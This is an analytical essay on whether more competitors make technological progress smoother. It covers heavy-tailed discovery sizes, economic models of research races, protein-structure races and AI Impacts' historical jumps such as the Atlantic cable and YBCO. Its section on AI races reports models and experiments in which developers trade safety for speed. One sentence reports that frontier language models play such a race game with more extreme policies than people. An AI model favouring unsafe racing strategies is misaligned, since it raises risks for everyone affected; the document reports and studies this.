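Averaging works badly when a few discoveries are far larger than the rest. A distribution is heavy-tailed if rare, very large values make up much of the total. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a discovery is larger than x is

P(X > x) = (x₀ / x)^a,

where x₀ is the smallest possible size. The index a sets how quickly large discoveries become rare. If a is 1.5, discoveries above a given size are about 32 times as common as those above ten times that size. If a is 0.7, they are only five times as common.

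For an index between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the standard deviation is infinite, so the square-root rule no longer applies. The largest discovery's share of the total falls roughly in proportion to K^(1/a − 1). With a = 1.5, this gives

4^(−1/3) = 0.63 and 100^(−1/3) = 0.22.

These figures show how fast the share falls, but the expected shares are lower, about 45 and 14 percent. If the sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which very large values are extremely rare, the largest discovery's share falls from 52 percent to 5 percent. It starts a little higher because an exponential distribution also allows very small discoveries, but it falls about tenfold rather than threefold.

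The difference is greater for big jumps. With a = 1.5, a single discovery equal to ten years of average progress comes about once in 330 years in the field with four discoveries a year, and once in 1,600 years in the field with 100. Twenty-five times as much effort therefore makes such jumps about five times rarer. If discovery sizes were exponentially distributed, such jumps would practically never happen in either field, so the distribution of sizes matters far more here than the number of people looking for discoveries.

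When the index a is below 1, even the mean is infinite, and the largest discovery's share of the total does not shrink toward zero. *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples* (Nguyen 2018) collects the theorems. The total is on average only 1/(1 − a) times the largest discovery, or 3.3 times for a = 0.7, however many discoveries there are. No real technology can improve without limit, so an infinite mean is an idealization. In practice, it means that a field may never make enough discoveries for its average to settle.

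Sornette and Zajdenweber, in *Economic returns of research*, built a similar model of a country's earnings from research. In their simulations, growth came mostly from a few lucky discoveries, and few years had the average growth rate. They had no good data on research returns, so they used the revenues of successful films, which have an index of about 1.5. Film revenues are a weak basis for the number, but the mechanism doesn't depend on it.

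Economics has a closer parallel for concentration. Gabaix (2011) showed in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* that shocks to individual firms do not cancel out across a whole economy when a few firms are very large, contrary to what economists used to argue. Shocks to the 100 largest American firms appear to explain about a third of the variation in output growth. In research, if every actor's progress fluctuates independently by the same percentage, total progress fluctuates by that percentage times the square root of the Herfindahl index. That square root is 0.45 for five equal rivals and 0.81 if one actor accounts for 80 percent of the total and four account for 5 percent each. This calculation overstates the effect of concentration if the dominant actor runs many separate projects whose fluctuations cancel out.

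### How unequal innovations are

Economists have mostly measured the size of innovations in money. In *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000) compared several collections of inventions, startups and drugs, and estimated the index from roughly the most valuable quarter of each collection.

| Sample | Number of cases | Share of value in the top tenth | Tail index |
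|---|---|---|---|
| German inventions with long-lived patents | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| American inventions with long-lived German patents | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Patents licensed by Harvard | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Patents licensed by six US universities | 350–466 | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Startups backed by venture capital, two samples | 383 and 670 | 62% and 59% | 0.97 and 0.90 |
| New drugs of the 1970s and early 1980s | 98 and 66 | 55% and 48% | 1.22 and 1.36 |

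Only the drugs have an index above 1, and even for them, averaging works slowly. Halving the largest drug's share of the total would take about 47 times as many drugs at an index of 1.22, or 14 times as many at 1.36. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, concluded that even a large number of projects leaves investors with substantial variability.

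The exact shape of the tail is uncertain. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) puts the index for the same drug data at about 2/3, which would make the mean infinite. The disagreement is not surprising, because Scherer and colleagues had only 23 and 17 drugs in the two tails they measured. In *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions* (1997), Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer found that a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of value follows a bell curve, fits the German patents better than a Pareto distribution.

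A lognormal distribution has a finite standard deviation, so averaging over enough innovations does eventually smooth progress. But if the top tenth of innovations holds 88 percent of the value, as with the German patents, the standard deviation s is about 20 times the mean m. Reducing the yearly fluctuation to 10 percent would then take some 42,000 independent innovations a year, instead of the 100 needed when s equals m. For the drugs of the 1970s, it would take about 600. For most fields, the choice between the two distributions therefore matters less in practice than in theory.

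A more serious doubt is whether money measures technical progress. A slightly better product can win a whole market and earn a thousand times as much as its nearest rival. Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, estimated an index of about 0.7 for the financial returns to patents but 3 to 5 for the number of times later patents cite them. Citations are a rough guide to technical influence, and the square-root rule holds when the index is above 2. Researchers also usually measure technical progress in percentages, which means adding up logarithms. The logarithm of a Pareto variable has an exponential distribution, which does not have a heavy tail. Supporters of the argument from competition can therefore reasonably say that the patent values exaggerate how lumpy technology is.

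Large payoffs can also build up gradually. Scherer and colleagues followed 53 high-technology companies after they went public in the mid-1980s. The tail index of the top 13 fell from 1.25 in 1987 to 0.72 in 1995, as nearly random monthly gains and losses spread the companies apart. The final values were extremely unequal, but this didn't require any company to make a single huge discovery.

However, luck alone doesn't seem to explain the inequality. When Scherer and colleagues gave every simulated firm the same potential profit and varied only its chances of technical and commercial success, the top tenth earned just 24 percent of the total. Their most detailed simulations suggested that the opportunities themselves were very unequal, which supports the idea that discoveries are naturally lumpy. They also fit the data better when the number of firms entering a race did not depend on market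 size. This counts somewhat against the premise that large rewards attract many investors.

Direct measurements of technical gains are rarer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated how much changes made between 2012 and 2023 reduced the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard. They removed components from small models one at a time, compared older and newer designs at several sizes, and extrapolated to the amounts of computing used in 2023. Together, the changes they could account for made training about 3,360 times as efficient. Replacing the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, contributed a factor of 352, or 72 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Adding the second-largest change, a better balance between model size and the amount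 of training text, brings the share to 88 percent. Most of the other changes each improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5.

So even on a logarithmic scale, one discovery can dominate a decade of progress. But part of the Transformer's gain came later. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage was about 77 times with 2017 computing budgets and grew as developers trained larger models. Their largest test models had fewer than 30 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, so the figure of 352 is a long extrapolation. They also did not test improvements in training data.

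A smaller example suggests that the order of discoveries matters as well as their size. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an AI agent redesigned an image-recognition model and raised its score by 27 percentage points. The first change it accepted produced about four-fifths of the gain, and a long series of small refinements produced the rest. This is only one agent working on one model, but the result is consistent with the premise that researchers find the easy gains early. Averaging assumes instead that large discoveries are as likely to come late as early. If the large ones tend to come first, progress in heavily worked fields should be smoother than the calculation implies, except where a large discovery is also hard to make.

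### The best and the second best

A field can progress smoothly while one rival stays far ahead, so the lead must be calculated separately. If each rival's result is an independent draw from the same distribution, the gap between the best and second-best results depends on the shape of that distribution. This assumption ignores that firms in a race may choose to spend more or take more risk.

| Rivals | Normal: expected gap, in standard deviations | Exponential: expected gap, in standard deviations | Pareto, a = 1.5: median ratio of best to second best |
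|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 1 | 1.59 |

If results are normally distributed (a bell curve), the best ones get closer together as more rivals join. If they are exponentially distributed, the expected gap between the top two stays the same, because the winner's likely lead doesn't depend on how high the second-best result is. The logarithm of a Pareto-distributed result is exponentially distributed, so with Pareto results the typical ratio between the top two stays the same. In half of all such races, the winner is at least 59 percent better than the runner-up, whether there are two rivals or a thousand.

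Which case applies depends on how rivals make their products. If each product combines hundreds of small improvements, the totals will be roughly normally distributed and more rivals will shrink the lead. The commenter who proposed the two-parameter model similarly argued that even a team with a brilliant idea has many fiddly details to work out. If everything depends on one discovery of very uncertain value, more rivals make the winner better but don't shrink its percentage lead over the runner-up.

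### When efforts are not independent

All of these calculations assume independence, which rivals in the same industry seldom have. If every pair of discoveries has a correlation ρ, the relative fluctuation becomes

(s/m) × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

If the standard deviation of discovery sizes equals their mean, and the sizes of any two discoveries in a year have a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of a year's total progress is 63 percent of its mean with four discoveries a year and 46 percent with 100. More effort cannot bring this share below about 45 percent unless the correlation falls.

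Shared methods are one source of correlation between laboratories. If every laboratory builds the same kind of model, an improvement to it helps all of them at once, and they may all miss the same better alternative. Their improvements can also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues found that a set of changes made training 7.9 times as efficient when combined, whereas multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7 times.

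A rival who copies the leader narrows the lead but adds no independent attempt at the next discovery, so ten companies copying one another may amount to only two or three separate searches. When one of them finds something large, the whole field may jump together, with nobody far ahead. How quickly the others catch up depends on what companies can keep to themselves. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how weaker AI developers catch up with stronger ones, assumes that everyone benefits from efficiency gains, but acknowledges that a leading company may hold some back through secret algorithms or its own data.

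A shared bottleneck can make rivals advance at the same time even if they never exchange ideas. If a hundred laboratories need the same machine and only one factory can make it, they all have to wait for it. The field looks competitive because it has many laboratories, but their next improvement depends on a single project.

Finally, the amount of effort in a field may depend on how lumpy its progress is. The critic in the 2021 discussion suggested that a field with many small, profitable improvements attracts many people because ordinary researchers can make them, while a field with a few large, difficult improvements attracts few. Crowded fields would then progress more smoothly even if the extra people did not cause this, and crowding would be only weak evidence against a large discovery later. Separating the two explanations would require looking at fields where effort rose for an outside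 reason, such as a war, while the available discoveries stayed the same.

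## What economic models of research races say about speed and risk

The averaging calculations took the amount of effort in a field as given. In practice, a company's rivals influence how much it spends and which projects it tries. Since the 1970s, economists have modelled these choices as a race for a prize, usually a patent, which gives the first inventor a temporary monopoly.

### When the first success comes

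Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, built the basic race. Each of n identical firms makes one payment at the start, which buys it a hazard rate h, the chance per year that it succeeds if it has not done so yet. A larger payment buys a higher rate, though eventually with diminishing returns. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. If the firms' luck is independent, their hazard rates add up to nh, and the expected time to the first success is

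1 / (nh).

One firm with a hazard rate of 0.10 a year takes 10 years on average to succeed. If five firms compete and each tries less hard, with a rate of 0.08, their combined rate is 0.40 and the first success takes 2.5 years on average. The chance that no firm has succeeded after ten years falls from 37 percent to 2 percent. Further rivals save less time. Ten firms with a rate of 0.07 each would take 1.4 years, only about one year less than five firms.

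Once a race has at least two firms, each further rival lowers everybody's effort in Loury's model. Suppose the prize is worth $100 million and firms discount future income at 5 percent a year. If a firm's rivals have a combined hazard rate a, its chance at the prize is worth

$100 million × h / (a + h + 0.05).

If a firm has one rival with a rate of 0.10, raising its own rate from 0.10 to 0.11 adds $2.3 million to this value. If it has four such rivals, the same increase adds only $1.5 million, because one of them will probably win anyway. The increase costs the same in both cases, so the firm with four rivals spends less on raising its rate.

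Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one assumption and got the opposite result. In their model, a firm pays a fixed cost to enter and then a yearly cost that ends as soon as anyone succeeds. If the same firm spends $4 million a year, it would pay up to $760,000 more a year to raise its rate to 0.11 with one rival, and up to $890,000 more with four. With four rivals, the race will probably end soon, so the firm would pay for the extra effort only briefly and would gain little by going slowly and hoping to win later.

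Real projects have both up-front and ongoing costs. A laboratory building is mostly an up-front cost, while a company can stop paying for rented computers once it has lost the race. In models with either kind of cost, more rivals make the first success come sooner, as long as firms do not react too strongly to changes in one another's spending.

However, hazard rates do not add up if rivals copy one another, and a head start may keep rivals out altogether. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a firm's chance of success depends on how long it has been doing research. If two firms would both lose money by racing to the end, any head start, no matter how small, deters the firm that is behind unless it can leapfrog the leader. A field with several capable firms may then have only one doing the research.

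### The same invention, sooner

Economists who model research races usually take a particular innovation or sequence of innovations as given and study when it will arrive and who will make it, according to *The Timing of Innovation*, a survey of this work (Reinganum, 1989). Models built this way cannot predict whether competition makes the innovation itself larger or smaller.

The date of an invention still affects the size of a jump measured in years. Suppose an invention equals 20 years of progress at the old rate, and the race for it starts on the day of the last record. If one firm makes it after 10 years, the jump is 20 minus 10, or 10 years. If five firms have just entered the field and one of them makes it after 2.5 years, the jump is 17.5 years. But if five firms had been competing all along, the old trend would have been four times as steep. The same invention would then equal only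 5 years of earlier progress, and the jump would be 2.5 years. In this example, long-standing competition makes the jump smaller, while a sudden rush of competitors makes it larger.

### Who tries for a large step

A company that dominates a market gains less from a new product than a newcomer does, because the new product replaces one that already earns money. Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962, and economists call it the replacement effect. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year and a better product would earn $150 million. The monopolist gains $50 million a year by introducing it, while a newcomer who takes over the whole market gains $150 million.

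The monopolist must also consider what happens if the newcomer invents the new product first. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) recounts a 1982 argument by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery that this threat can give the monopolist the stronger incentive to innovate. If the new product is only modestly better, both firms may stay in the market, with the newcomer earning, say, $70 million and the old monopolist $40 million. The monopolist would then be $110 million better off owning the invention than letting the newcomer have it. The newcomer would gain only $70 million from it, so the monopolist will outbid the newcomer to keep its monopoly.

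This advantage disappears if the innovation is drastic, meaning so much better that its owner can charge a monopoly price and still drive everyone else out. Whoever wins then earns $150 million, and the loser earns nothing. If the research takes an uncertain amount of time, the monopolist also keeps earning $100 million a year until somebody succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that, in such a race, the motive to pre-empt rivals can outweigh the replacement effect only if the innovation is not drastic.

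*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) fitted a model of competing firms to data on hard disk manufacturers from 1981 to 1998. Established firms had strong reasons to pre-empt newcomers and could innovate much more cheaply, but were still slower to innovate. Their reluctance to compete with their own products explained at least 57 percent of the gap.

In the argument from competition, the kind of rival therefore matters as well as the number. A newcomer with no existing profits to protect may add a lot to the search for drastic innovations, making a large step more likely, while a second established firm with a profitable product may add little.

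### How much risk rivals take

Firms also choose between safe and risky projects. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, modelled two rivals in a race where society benefits only from the better result. The winner receives the full value of that result and the loser nothing.

In their example, one firm has a project whose quality will be between 4 and 5, with every value equally likely. Its rival can choose a project with the same range or a riskier one that ranges from 3 to 6. Both options have an average quality of 4.5 and give the rival an even chance of winning. But the riskier project produces better results when it wins, so choosing it raises the rival's expected reward from 2.33 to 2.61. The first firm's expected reward falls from 2.33 to 2.28, because it now loses with some results that would have won before. Society gains 0.22 and the rival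 gains 0.28. If the riskier project costs an extra 0.25, the rival will still choose it, even though society would be better off if it did not.

If both firms gamble, the expected quality of the better result rises from 4.67 to 5. The chance that the better result exceeds 5 rises from zero to 56 percent, and the expected gap between the firms triples. The incentive to gamble grows with the number of rivals. Against nine firms with safe projects, a tenth firm wins 10 percent of the time if it also plays safe and 37 percent of the time if it gambles.

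Dasgupta and Maskin compare the choices of competing firms with the choices that would be best for society, not with those of a monopolist. A single owner of both laboratories would also pay for one to gamble if it cost less than 0.22, because the owner needs only one good result. In this example, competition changes the decision only if the gamble costs between 0.22 and 0.28. The model therefore does not show that merging rivals would make research cautious.

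Economists disagree about whether rivals take too much risk. Dasgupta and Maskin's result requires that very good outcomes are not too rare. Klette and de Meza's *Is the Market Biased Against Risky R&D?* (1986) studies patent races in which a project is as likely to finish early as late. It finds that firms never take less risk than is best for society and may take more, but only if there are few competitors. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee's *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (1986) finds that the difference between firms' choices and what is best for society depends on how lopsided the distribution of outcomes is. Cabral's *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios* (1994) finds instead that competing firms take too little risk.

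Dasgupta and Maskin assume that the winner receives all the benefit of a large invention. This assumption is important because inventors have less reason to gamble on a very valuable invention if their share of the benefit shrinks as the invention's value grows.

### Whether rivals try the same things

Dasgupta and Maskin also conclude that rivals choose projects that are too similar. A firm that tries an unusual approach makes it more likely that at least one of the two firms succeeds. Some of that benefit goes to its rival, which is now more likely to succeed alone, so the firm has too little reason to be different. This result assumes that unusual approaches cost more. If they cost the same and were equally promising, the firms would choose the most different projects available, which would also be best for society. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee found that similarity in itself matters to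 neither firms nor society.

Adding projects does little to even out progress if the projects are similar, but more competition does not necessarily lead to more copying. In the model in *The road not taken*, stronger competition between products leads firms to duplicate less of one another's research and collectively try a greater variety of approaches. Total spending can rise or fall, depending on whether the fall in duplication or the increase in variety has the larger effect.

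Rivals may also crowd into the same problems. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) found that a competitive market puts too many resources into the problems with the highest returns and solves them too soon. The problems left open are less valuable than they would be under the best allocation. This supports the premise that competitors take the best opportunities early, but only for opportunities whose value they can recognize. It also implies that they neglect less obviously profitable problems, where someone may later make a large advance.

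### Leaders and laggards

Firms that are behind have more reason to gamble. Suppose a race has one round left and the laggard is two steps behind. A safe project advances either firm by one step. A gamble has a 10 percent chance of advancing it by ten steps and otherwise achieves nothing, so the average advance is also one step. If the leader plays safe, the laggard will lose if it does the same, but has a 10 percent chance of winning if it gambles.

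Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the follower takes more risk than the leader in a race without a fixed end. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, which models a two-stage race, also finds that the follower is more likely to take the riskier path, while the leader invests more.

A firm that makes the same moves as the leader never catches up, so being different can matter as much to a laggard as taking risks. In Cabral (2000), *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, the laggard therefore chooses a different path even if it is less promising. On average this puts it further behind, but occasionally it overtakes the leader by a route the leader did not try.

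Competitors in a close race may take risks. In *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance*, Cabral and Anderson found that patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. Under a further condition, both take risks when neither is far ahead, and one of them soon becomes dominant. So one firm could still gain a large lead in a field where several are nearly level today.

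### Competition and patents

The best-known evidence on competition and innovation comes from *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005), which covers 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. It counts patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited more often, and treats an industry as more competitive when its firms earned lower profits relative to sales.

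They found that innovation first rises with competition and then falls, forming an inverted U. Innovation peaked where profits, after the cost of capital, were about 5 percent of sales, a typical level for the industries in the sample. On their preferred estimate, patenting was roughly a third below its peak where profits were either 1 percent or 10 percent of sales.

Aghion and colleagues explain the curve by how close rivals are in technology. When two firms are level, stronger competition cuts their current profits, and each can escape that pressure by moving ahead. When one firm is far behind, competition reduces what it would earn by catching up, so it tries less. Their model also predicts that stronger competition increases the average technological distance between leaders and followers, and their data support this.

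Innovation may also change competition, since a successful inventor can come to dominate an industry. To separate cause from effect, Aghion and colleagues used policy changes that altered competition at different times in different industries, including privatizations under Margaret Thatcher and the European single market. They still found an inverted U. When they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, the curve had the same shape, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

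Later work casts doubt on how widely the curve applies. Juan Correa (2012), in *Innovation and Competition: An Unstable Relationship*, reanalysed the British data and found a break in the early 1980s, when the United States set up a new court for patent appeals. Innovation rose with competition before the break and had no clear relationship with it afterward. Aamir Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among American manufacturers. Earlier work by Richard Blundell, Griffith and Van Reenen had found a positive relationship in Britain, using a list of more than 4,000 innovations that experts considered technologically important and commercially successful. Griffith and Van Reenen recount that industries facing more competition went on to produce more innovations, but that within an industry, firms with larger market shares were more innovative.

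None of these results measures the size of individual steps. In a count weighted by citations, one patent with 100 citations adds as much as 50 patents with two each. An industry could be at the peak of the inverted U because it made one great advance or many small ones.

### Racing to publish proteins

Data from structural biology come closer to measuring how competition affects a single piece of research. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit nearly all their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which also scores how well each model fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used what scientists could have known about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would receive.

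Protein structures at the 90th percentile for scientific promise were 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race between teams than those at the 10th percentile. Researchers finished the more promising structures more than two months faster, but the results were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

The most promising proteins might be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein also looked at government-funded groups whose job was to solve a wide variety of structures and who had less interest in publishing first. In these groups, quality fell less steeply as a protein's promise rose, which suggests that racing explains at least part of the drop in quality. In a separate survey experiment, scientists expected to work faster and do fewer checks if they believed a project was very competitive.

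Other teams later redid many of the poor structures, and the field recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The repetition was wasteful, but it split what could have been one careful advance into a rough early version and a better later one. This is direct evidence of one way competition can make steps smaller, though the structures were ordinary research and none was remotely comparable to an atomic bomb.

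The rewards in this field also differ from those in the theoretical races. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. A team that can still publish after losing has less reason to take large risks to win than a firm that gets nothing for second place.

### Races to build AI

Models of AI races are mostly about whether competition makes developers careless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) directly states the assumption behind them, that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely.

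In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race in which each team has a random level of ability and chooses how cautious to be. The team with the highest ability minus caution wins, and a less cautious winner makes disaster more likely. If a team gains nothing when another wins, and everyone knows everyone's ability, the most able team can be only as cautious as its lead over the second best allows. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. If the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's caution, it averages 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. This is an extreme case, but it shows why closer competition can be more dangerous even if it makes progress smoother.

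Experiments have since put people in similar races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants each ran an imaginary company for ten rounds on average, choosing between safe and unsafe development in every round. The paper reports that those who fell behind turned to unsafe development, much as theory predicts for laggards.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a game of this kind from two companies to any number and finds that frontier language models play it with more extreme policies than people do. In each round, a safe choice moves a company forward 1 step and an unsafe choice moves it 1.5. Each unsafe choice also raises the chance of a later setback, but only the winner can suffer one, so a company that expects to lose risks nothing by choosing the unsafe option.

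In this game, the unsafe choice is faster but never produces a sudden advance, because no company can move more than 1.5 steps in a round. Whether more rivals lead to larger steps depends largely on how the reward is divided. If the first usable result earns most of the credit, as with protein structures, rivals have reason to publish early and leave improvements for later. If only the best result earns anything, they have reason to gamble on a large advance. In both cases, the first success usually comes sooner when there are more rivals.

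## Whether past jumps came in neglected fields

In theory, competition can make single steps either smaller or larger, so the historical record matters. AI Impacts' survey of past trends is useful here because its researchers measured every jump the same way.

Grace gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another. Twelve had at least one large, robust jump, meaning a clear break worth more than a century of progress. Ten events caused these jumps. On average, the jumps made up about 14 percent of all the progress in a trend, or 38 percent in trends that had at least one.

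AI Impacts calls its results only a loose upper bound on how common jumps are, because the researchers were looking for jumps. It also did not test whether effort makes jumps less likely. Grace lists this as an open question, and asks whether jumps come easily in trends that people don't care about. Even a rough answer requires going back through the ten events.

### The ten events

For each event, we can ask how many rivals there were, who was spending money, and whether anyone was trying to improve the measure that jumped. The event fits the argument from competition if few people were seriously trying to improve it. The answers below are judgments, and several depend on how broadly we define the field.

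| Event and measure | Jump in years | Rivals and spending | Was anyone trying to improve this measure? | Neglected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC: height of structures | Over 1,000 | One king, with the labor of a whole state | Nobody is known to have tried for such a height before | Yes |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858: ship size | About 400 | Many shipowners, but only one company paying for a ship this large | Others wanted profitable ships, not the largest possible | Yes |
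| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858: speed of a short message | 2,085 | One cable company, but many shipping companies | Yes, ships competed on speed | Depends on the boundary |
| Second Atlantic cable, 1866: same measure | 1,335 | The same leader, with new investors and one rival overland line | Yes | Depends on the boundary |
| Paris Gun, 1918: altitude | 227 | Many armies buying guns, but one project of this kind | No, the army wanted range | Yes |
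| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919: crossing speed | 351 | Several teams, after heavy wartime spending on aircraft | Aviators wanted to get across, while liners competed on speed | No |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931: length of span | Over 100 | One public authority paid, but other builders had set three suspension-bridge records since 1924 | Only as far as a particular river required | Unclear |
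| Atomic bomb, 1945: explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 | Weak rivals in fission, but great powers spending heavily on munitions | Yes | Depends on the boundary |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957: speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Two superpowers with very large budgets | They wanted range, which required speed | No |
| The superconductor YBCO, 1987: highest working temperature | 140 | Laboratories in several countries, after a rush that began in late 1986 | Yes | No |

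Three events fit the argument, three do not, and four could count for or against it. The ten are not fully independent, because the same businessman led both cable projects and the *Great Eastern* laid the second cable.

### Abilities that nobody had used

The pyramid, the *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun all lacked rivals, and in each case somebody also pushed a measure far beyond what others had thought worth attempting.

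Germany used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away, and its shells rose about 25 miles. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building. The Paris Gun fired a small payload, needed new barrels often and was accurate enough only to hit a city. The army wanted to frighten Parisians, and the altitude was a by-product. The ship *Great Eastern* was also impractical. It never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years before its owners sold it.

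Korzekwa leaves many record ships and buildings out of an account of major technological advances because they seem to have appeared mainly when someone had the means and the desire to build something big, not because methods or materials had changed much. The Egyptians set four more height records in the century or so after Djoser's pyramid, but then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

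These cases support the premise that large gains can remain where few people have tried. But people had good reasons to neglect these measures. Shipowners wanted cheap transport and generals wanted to destroy targets, and neither the *Great Eastern* nor the Paris Gun was a jump on those measures. We therefore can't infer from these three events how often jumps occur on a measure that many people value and try to improve.

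The George Washington Bridge is harder to classify. Its main span was nearly twice as long as the previous record, partly because its designer relied on a new, unconfirmed theory that long bridge decks could be much thinner than usual. Grace also points out that New York had an unusually good reason to cross a wide river there. Other engineers were building long suspension bridges at the time, but a city wouldn't pay for a longer span than it needed just to set a record.

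### Racing across the Atlantic

Four of the ten events concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Shipping companies had competed over faster crossings for decades, so this measure was hardly neglected. Laying a telegraph cable across the ocean was a much smaller field. Cyrus Field, an American businessman, led all five attempts between 1857 and 1866. The first working cable failed after about a month, and Field could not raise enough money for another attempt until 1864. Grace thinks Field's persistence may have brought fast transatlantic messages years sooner.

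A single person like Field would probably have mattered less if several rich companies had been laying cables. But the companies would still have produced a jump, because a cable can't carry messages until it is complete. Field did have a rival by 1866. The American telegraph company Western Union was building a line to Europe through Alaska and Siberia, but abandoned it after the second Atlantic cable worked.

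The 1919 flight is a clearer counterexample. The *Daily Mail*, a London newspaper, had offered a £10,000 prize in 1913 and renewed the offer after the war. Four teams came to Newfoundland in the spring of 1919 to compete for it, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Aviation*. The US Navy sent three seaplanes on a separate route, and a British newspaper quoted by Century Ireland complained at the time that 60 American warships were patrolling it. According to Hartley's *Crossing the Atlantic in 1919, Part I*, the winners flew a modified version of a plane designed to bomb Berlin, so years of military spending had gone into the aircraft before it won the prize.

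The aviators were not competing on speed, and supporters of the argument from competition could cite this in reply. The rules allowed 72 hours for the crossing, and a team that took that long would have averaged about 23 knots, slower than the fastest liners. But the shipping companies did compete on speed, and the airplane still beat their record by a factor of four. The jump came from the threshold in range, and more rivals would not have removed that threshold.

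### The superconductor race

Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Those that work at higher temperatures are cheaper to cool, so physicists spent decades trying to raise the maximum temperature. Progress was slow. The best material known in 1911 worked up to about 4 kelvin (K), or 4 degrees above absolute zero. By 1973 the record was about 23 K, and it stayed there for 13 years.

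Physics Today's *Superconductivity seen above the boiling point of nitrogen* describes how researchers at Bell Labs, Westinghouse and elsewhere had mostly searched among metal compounds. By the late 1970s, some were convinced that the most successful family of these compounds could not superconduct at much higher temperatures. Many physicists believed that no material could do so above about 30 K.

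In *Perovskite-Type Oxides* (1987), Bednorz and Müller recount how they began testing metal oxides for superconductivity at IBM's Zurich laboratory in 1983, at first sharing another group's equipment and often measuring late in the evening. A few oxides were already known to superconduct, but only at 13 K or below. After more than two years without success, Bednorz read an article about an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper by French chemists, who were interested in it as a catalyst and had not looked for superconductivity. In January 1986, Bednorz and Müller found signs of superconductivity in a similar mixture, and within two weeks they had raised the onset temperature to 35 K.

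This first step fits the argument from competition fairly well, because many people had worked on the measure but few had worked on the approach that succeeded. It also shows that having many researchers does little to prevent a jump if they all pursue the same approach. However, the step was modest. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts it at 26 years, and Grace does not count it as robust because earlier progress had been uneven.

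The large jump came a year later, after more laboratories had entered the field. By the end of 1986, groups in Tokyo, Beijing and at Bell Labs had independently achieved superconductivity at up to 40 K. Time described a nearly moribund branch of physics that had suddenly become the hottest thing around, with large industrial and government laboratories joining in. In late January 1987, a team in Huntsville, Alabama, working with colleagues in Houston, found that an oxide of yttrium, barium and copper, now called YBCO, superconducts at 93 K.

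AI Impacts estimates that the record had been rising by 0.41 K a year, so going from 35 K to 93 K was worth

(93 − 35) / 0.41 = about 141 years,

or 140 after subtracting the year that had passed. The rivals did produce some intermediate results. If we start from the 40 K that they had reached by December, the jump is still about 129 years. The Houston group had also seen signs of superconductivity at 52 K in a sample under high pressure. Starting from there gives about 100 years. Competition filled in part of the gap, but the steps were only weeks apart.

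The Huntsville and Houston team also had no exclusive idea or unusual resources. Riordon, in *Superconductivity at 93K in a New Mixed-Phase Y-Ba-Cu-O Compound System*, calls them a long shot in a field dominated by IBM, Bell Labs, Argonne National Laboratory and foreign groups. According to Physics Today, a researcher in Tokyo announced a similar result on February 21, before the team had revealed its material. On February 25, the American laboratory Bellcore found superconductivity at 91 K in samples it had made on January 3. Without the Huntsville team, the same jump would probably have come within weeks.

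YBCO is therefore a jump in a contested field, but the field had been contested for only a few months. Just one of the 3,080 abstracts for the American Physical Society's March 1987 meeting was about the new oxides, yet by the time of the meeting, more than a thousand physicists were waiting outside the room for a session on them. Supporters can reasonably say that easy gains remained because most competitors had only just entered the field. That reply is consistent with their argument, but it makes a large number of current competitors much weaker evidence against a jump. A surprise can open a new approach, and the rivals who rush into it may find the largest gain almost at once.

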